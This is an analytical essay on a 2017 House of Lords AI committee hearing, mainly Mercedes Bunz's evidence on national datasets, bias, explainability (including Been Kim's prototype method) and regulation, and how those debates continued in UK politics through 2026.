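Bunz's fourth proposal, which the committee had left out in 2018, was a leading subject in Parliament by 2026 because of concern about access to American AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told MPs in July that the US had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models. She called this a "watershed moment" that proved there was "a kill switch" (Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026)).

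Onwurah was presenting the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026), published two days earlier. The report called for an "over-arching plan" for technology sovereignty, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). She complained that there were so many definitions of sovereignty that businesses could not tell what the Government intended to buy or support. In a Commons debate in March, she had quoted the Secretary of State as saying that it meant having what the UK needed "to become a global leader in AI", while another minister spoke of security, safety and resilience (Hansard (2026)). One member of her committee suggested a simpler test, that technology is sovereign if a foreign power could not switch it off (Westminster Brief).

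By that test, Bunz's remedy would not have been enough. A country with excellent datasets can still lose access to the models it uses them with. A British company that fine-tunes a model that runs only on an American supplier's computers can lose its own version along with the original. Good data helps more when the company can download the model and run it on its own machines.

Ministers have also moved away from her emphasis on data. In September 2025 Lord Vallance said that the Government was building sovereign capabilities in "hardware, software and data" (Hansard (2025)). According to Onwurah, in July 2026 the Secretary of State named frontier models, chips and computing power, but not data, as the parts she would like Britain to control. In November another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was still asking the Government in *China and the UK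 economy* (2026) to "define what Britain must control".

Data might be more useful as something to bargain with. The Government has tended to think of sovereignty as leverage, an approach that Onwurah's committee criticised, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. NHS records are among the few things Britain has that American AI companies cannot easily get elsewhere. But they give the Government leverage only if it agrees terms before sharing the records, as Lynch wanted. Baroness Kidron complained in July 2025 that departments were signing contracts with global AI companies without regard to Parliament's concerns about protecting valuable datasets (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

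## Bias, unexplained decisions and public understanding

Bunz also favoured government-made datasets because they could be less biased. In AI, bias is a pattern in data or in a system's output that leads to unrepresentative or discriminatory decisions. Baroness Grender had read Bunz's written proposal for government guidance on creating datasets, and towards the end of the hearing she asked whether guidelines were enough. She said she and one or two other members were impatient about prejudice, even "in the gender context alone".

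Bunz said that AI had to be "tested and contestable" in areas such as policing. She argued that the Government could keep gender bias out of datasets if it helped develop them, but that this would not happen if it left the work to Google and Facebook. She also mentioned an app that was already tagging people as animals when its makers found out. This was probably Google Photos, which had mistaken black people for gorillas. According to the House of Lords report, Google had still not fixed the program nearly three years later and had instead stopped users from searching for gorillas. The case supports Bunz's argument for testing before release, but it does not show that a government would have tested any better.

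Grender called this "quite a passive approach" and asked whether anyone could trust government on prejudice when it had made so little progress on equal pay. Bunz asked if she wanted a legal or a technical solution, and Grender said that either would do. Bunz then said that researchers were developing methods to test datasets, and that their progress would depend on public money. She also wanted "a certain amount of regulation", because "we do not allow other publications to be completely biased". She added that many laws already existed but were not enforced enough.

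The charge of passivity is fair for guidance, which companies can ignore, but not for national datasets, which would be a large public project to build. Bunz's comparison with publishing is weak because British newspapers may be partisan and only broadcasters have to be impartial. She also had no real answer to Grender's doubt about government. The state itself produces police records, and they show whom officers stopped and arrested rather than who committed crimes. Several American states were using the COMPAS system to help judges with sentencing and parole. One witness cited investigations that found it often overestimated the risk that black defendants would reoffend and underestimated the risk for white defendants. Durham Constabulary had begun to look at similar systems for deciding whether to keep suspects in custody. In such cases, Bunz's demand for systems that people can contest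 is more useful than her trust in official data.

### When the data is accurate

Wachter saw a different problem. "AI shows us the world as it is", she told the committee, and the world is biased. Her example was a bank that bases loan decisions on salary and employment history. These criteria seem fair because they help predict who will repay, but women on average earn less than men and often have less work experience because they take care of children.

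In an invented example, a bank lends to anyone who earns at least £30,000. Of 1,000 men who apply, 600 earn enough, and of 1,000 women, 450 do. The bank accepts 60% of the men and 45% of the women, although every salary in its files is correct. Adding the records of ten times as many women would not close the gap, because 45% of them would still earn enough.

Better data could help if salary were a worse guide to repayment for women than for men. Suppose that 90% of lower-paid women would repay but only 70% of lower-paid men. Together, about 82% would repay, so a bank that wants at least 85% refuses them all, even though the women as a group meet its standard. A lower salary limit for women would probably break equality law, but the bank could look for a better guide than salary, such as whether applicants have paid their rent on time. Wachter wanted social scientists involved for this reason,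 as they study why people earn what they earn. But if lower-paid men and women repay equally often, the bank's prediction is right for both, and somebody has to decide whether to narrow the gap anyway, which better data cannot settle.

In paragraph 108, the committee accepted that bias can arise both when a dataset gives an inaccurate picture of society and when it accurately reflects something unfair. It gives the example of a program that learns to screen job applications from an employer's past choices, and so learns the prejudices of past interviewers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, added that an algorithm can exaggerate the bias in its data or create new bias.

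Most of the solutions in paragraph 114 are for inaccurate data. Several witnesses, including Bunz, thought the Government could release datasets that represent the whole population. This makes sense because companies collect most of their data from customers, and people with little money or few smart devices leave fewer records, whereas the NHS treats almost everyone. The paragraph also reports Bunz's proposal for guidance, but the committee did not recommend such guidance.

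The committee did recommend, in paragraph 121, public funding for tools to audit training datasets, with applications by spring 2019. Industry would be encouraged to use the tools, and regulators could later make their use compulsory. This is close to what Bunz told Grender about testing datasets and paying for the research. The bank's records would pass an audit that only counted men and women, but the committee also wanted the tools to show whether a dataset was likely to lead to prejudiced decisions once a system had learned from it. That would reveal the difference between the bank's 60% and 45%, though someone would still have to judge whether it was unfair.

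### Been Kim's prototypes

Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the witnesses whether to restrict "black-box algorithms" in high-risk areas such as health, finance, law and the military. A black box is a system whose decisions nobody can fully explain. In a deep neural network, data passes through so many layers of processing that even the developers may not know which factors produced a result.

Wachter thought such areas needed safeguards. She wanted systems to explain their decisions where possible, and auditors to check them or certify them in advance where they could not. Denham said that no black box should be completely free from oversight. Bunz argued that the problem was on its way to being solved, since the Pentagon's research agency DARPA was developing explainable AI and researchers were catching up with the GDPR. She also cited "a young computer scientist called Been Kim", who had found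 a way to search huge datasets for what an algorithm treats as a prototype and for the minority that does not follow the rule. Bunz did not say whether she would restrict anything.

This is almost certainly the method that Kim and two colleagues published in 2016 in *Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* Kim had also worked with prototypes in 2014, but the "minority" in Bunz's description matches what the later paper calls criticisms. Prototypes are typical examples that represent a dataset well, while criticisms come from the parts of the dataset that the prototypes represent badly.

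To find prototypes, the method compares a small selection of examples with the whole dataset. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), a study that uses the method, describes a score with three parts:

score = (average similarity among the prototypes) − 2 × (average similarity between the prototypes and the data) + (average similarity within the data)

A low score means the selection closely resembles the dataset. The program starts with an empty list. It tries every example, adds the one that lowers the score most, and repeats this until it has enough prototypes.

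A data set might contain ten pictures of aeroplanes, eight in the sky and two on a white background. Two pictures count as fully similar (1) if they have the same background and completely different (0) if they do not. The average similarity within the data, counting each picture's similarity to itself, is 0.68. A prototype in the sky matches eight of the ten pictures and scores 1 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.68 = 0.08. A prototype on white matches two and scores 1 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.68 = 1.28. The program prefers the lower score, so it chooses a picture in the sky. Adding a second picture in the sky would keep the score at 0.08, while adding one on white would raise it to 0.18. Both prototypes therefore show planes in the sky, and a person who saw only those would not learn about the two pictures on white.

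Criticisms are meant to correct this. A second calculation selects them from the places where the prototypes and the data differ most. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives an example from CIFAR, a well-known set of small photographs. The criticisms were planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes, which suggests that most planes in the set are passenger aircraft in the sky. A program trained on it might therefore rely on the sky to recognise a plane. In a pilot study by Kim and her colleagues, participants classified examples most accurately when they had seen both prototypes and criticisms, according to *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to label.

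The method mainly explains a dataset. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes its aim as "to find a small subset of data that can represent the entire data set". Such a subset may help people guess what a model will do, which Kim's team also tested. But the pictures of planes on white backgrounds only suggest that a program may rely on the sky. To find out whether it does, someone has to test the program itself, for instance by changing the background of a picture. A woman whom the bank refuses would learn even less from a list of typical borrowers, because the list would not show which fact about her led to the refusal.

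Bunz answered a question about decisions by citing a method for examining data. The method suited Grender's question better, and Bunz brought up prototypes again when answering it. An auditor could use criticisms to find groups that a dataset barely covers.

### The committee's stricter rule

The committee was less willing to wait for research. In paragraph 105 of its report, it said it was "not acceptable" to deploy any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It added that the use of deep neural networks might have to be delayed if they could not yet do this.

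Some witnesses had argued against such a rule. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh wanted to license critical systems that passed standard tests, regardless of how they worked internally, and others pointed out that human decisions can be just as hard to follow. These are good objections in medicine, where a hospital can later check whether a diagnosis was right. A patient might well prefer an accurate program whose decisions cannot be explained to a less accurate one whose decisions can. The objections are weaker for loans, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An explanation may therefore be the only thing an applicant can challenge.

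DeepMind's system for eye scans, which Bunz admired, shows how hard the rule would be to apply. One neural network marks the different tissues and signs of disease on a scan, and a second uses that map to recommend a referral. A doctor can check the map, but the map does not fully explain how the second network reached its recommendation. The committee did not say how much explanation would be enough.

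The GDPR also did less to encourage explainable AI than Bunz suggested. The provision that witnesses called a "right to an explanation" covers only significant decisions made entirely by computer. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, since officials more often use a system's output as advice. He preferred the French law on public bodies, which also covers partly automated decisions. At the end of the hearing, Wachter chose a binding right to explanation as her most important recommendation.

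Bunz predicted that within a few years people would be less willing to accept AI that worked "as a black box". This has not happened. The most widely used AI systems are now large language models, neural networks far bigger than those of 2017, and nobody can fully explain how they reach a particular answer. If a user asks a language model for its reasons, it can produce a fluent reply that a reader could easily take for the explanation the committee demanded. But that reply is more text from the same system and may not match the calculation that produced the answer. In her 2024 evidence to the Lords, Bunz still listed AI's "black box" among the problems to solve, and suggested that good datasets could make it more transparent. Datasets can show what a model was trained on, which helps to trace a bias to its source, but they cannot show how the model uses what it learned.

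### Existing law and five principles

The committee did not want a law on AI to enforce its demand for explanations. It concluded in paragraph 386 that blanket "AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It thought each sector's regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, and that those responsible for safety-critical uses must be able to insist on more transparent systems, even if these were less accurate.

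The committee had heard several arguments against a general law. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey thought that companies would stop calling their products AI to avoid it, and the law firm Kemp Little said that detailed rules go out of date almost as soon as they pass. Others wanted immediate action, but the committee complained that few witnesses could say which rules they had in mind. Bunz didn't specify any either. She asked for some regulation and better enforcement, but didn't name a law that regulators were failing to enforce.

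The committee largely agreed with her on enforcement. It worried that existing regulators would lack the resources for the extra work and wanted the National Audit Office to advise on this, especially for Denham's office. Denham had told the hearing that preparing for the GDPR while doing everything else felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car".

For the gaps that the law left, the committee proposed a voluntary code based on five principles:

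1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. It should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to reduce the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

Bias and unexplained decisions both come under the second principle. The third comes closest to Bunz's idea of collective data, because it gives communities as well as individuals an interest in data. But it only protects communities from loss, while Bunz wanted the state to create something for them.

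The committee hoped that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, or a similar body, would check whether companies kept to the code, and perhaps withdraw its approval from those that did not. Evidence it had heard gave reasons to doubt this would work. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company made sure staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer because, as a technologist, this was "not my core thinking". Mike Lynch, who had warned about giving away NHS data, thought only law would be enough, since people did not agree on what was acceptable. The committee said the code could later become the basis of a statute.

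Successive governments have kept to the committee's general approach. In November 2025 a member of Parliament asked what the Government was doing to set up standard tests for bias in AI datasets, and whether it would consider rules on the quality of training data. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK" through existing rules, such as those on data protection and competition (Hansard). Saying that these laws exist does not address Bunz's point in 2017 that such laws needed better enforcement.

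Lord Holmes, who had asked the question about black boxes, sat on the committee that rejected a general law. In June 2026 he told the Lords that Britain needed "a cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary debates. Bunz had also become more specific by 2024, when she asked for "AI-specific legislation", mainly to remove the uncertainty about training data that was costing small companies a lot in legal fees.

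### Hype and the fear of data

Bunz, the only former reporter on the panel, said almost nothing at the hearing about how the media covered AI. Her closest remark, that "we do not talk about data in a nuanced enough way", was about treating health and transport data differently. Lord Giddens raised that day's news that 126 million users had seen content from Russian sites on Facebook, and Denham described her office's investigation into the targeting of voters. Bunz talked about access to data for researchers and small firms.

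The committee had heard from journalists three weeks earlier, in questions 9 to 17. In the session just before theirs, Dame Wendy Hall had said researchers like her could not explain AI to the public, but the "very clever journalists" coming next could help. The journalists were less hopeful. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times said an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed to get twice as many clicks, and the committee heard that some reporters were exaggerating their coverage of AI to attract readers and advertising.

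Others blamed the researchers. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter complained of "utter puff" in the media but thought that scientists were responsible for getting better stories published. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, who study the ethics of robots, said that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. Many researchers blamed Hollywood and the press, and feared a public reaction like the one against genetically modified crops.

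In a survey for the Royal Society published in April 2017, 89% of people knew of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, but only 9% had heard the term "machine learning". Many people could therefore use or be affected by such a system without knowing what it was.

The committee concluded in paragraph 50 that the press was sometimes sensationalist, but that the Government should not interfere with reporting or try to promote "an entirely positive view" of AI. It said the Government should explain the risks as well. In paragraphs 56 to 59, the committee argued that people do not need to understand AI in general, but should know when a system is involved in an important decision about them, so that they can challenge it. It left industry to arrange this voluntarily and recommended learning from AdChoices, a scheme for labelling targeted advertisements. The committee itself called that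 scheme "largely ineffective", which was a good reason to make the labels compulsory.

Bunz said more about public attitudes in her 2024 evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee, where she called on the Government to move the conversation about data from "a culture of fear to a culture of care and opportunities". She cited a government survey in which as many as a third of people expected only certain privileged groups to benefit from data, and a 2021 YouGov poll in which 75% of British adults were worried about control of their personal data. She proposed funding and celebrating projects that showed the benefits.

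"Fear" does not quite describe what the government survey found, because a person who expects the benefits of AI to go to a privileged few may understand the matter well, particularly if hospitals agree to poor terms with companies. Publicity alone would not change that expectation, and it could easily become the one-sided promotion that the committee had warned against. But Bunz wanted the showcase projects to earn trust by asking for people's consent or at least letting them opt out.

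She also wanted public support for tools that let people search a dataset for their work or personal data, as artists already could with the website Have I Been Trained. The committee had wanted to tell people when AI was used to make a decision about them. Bunz's proposal would let them find out much earlier, when a developer was using their data to build the system.
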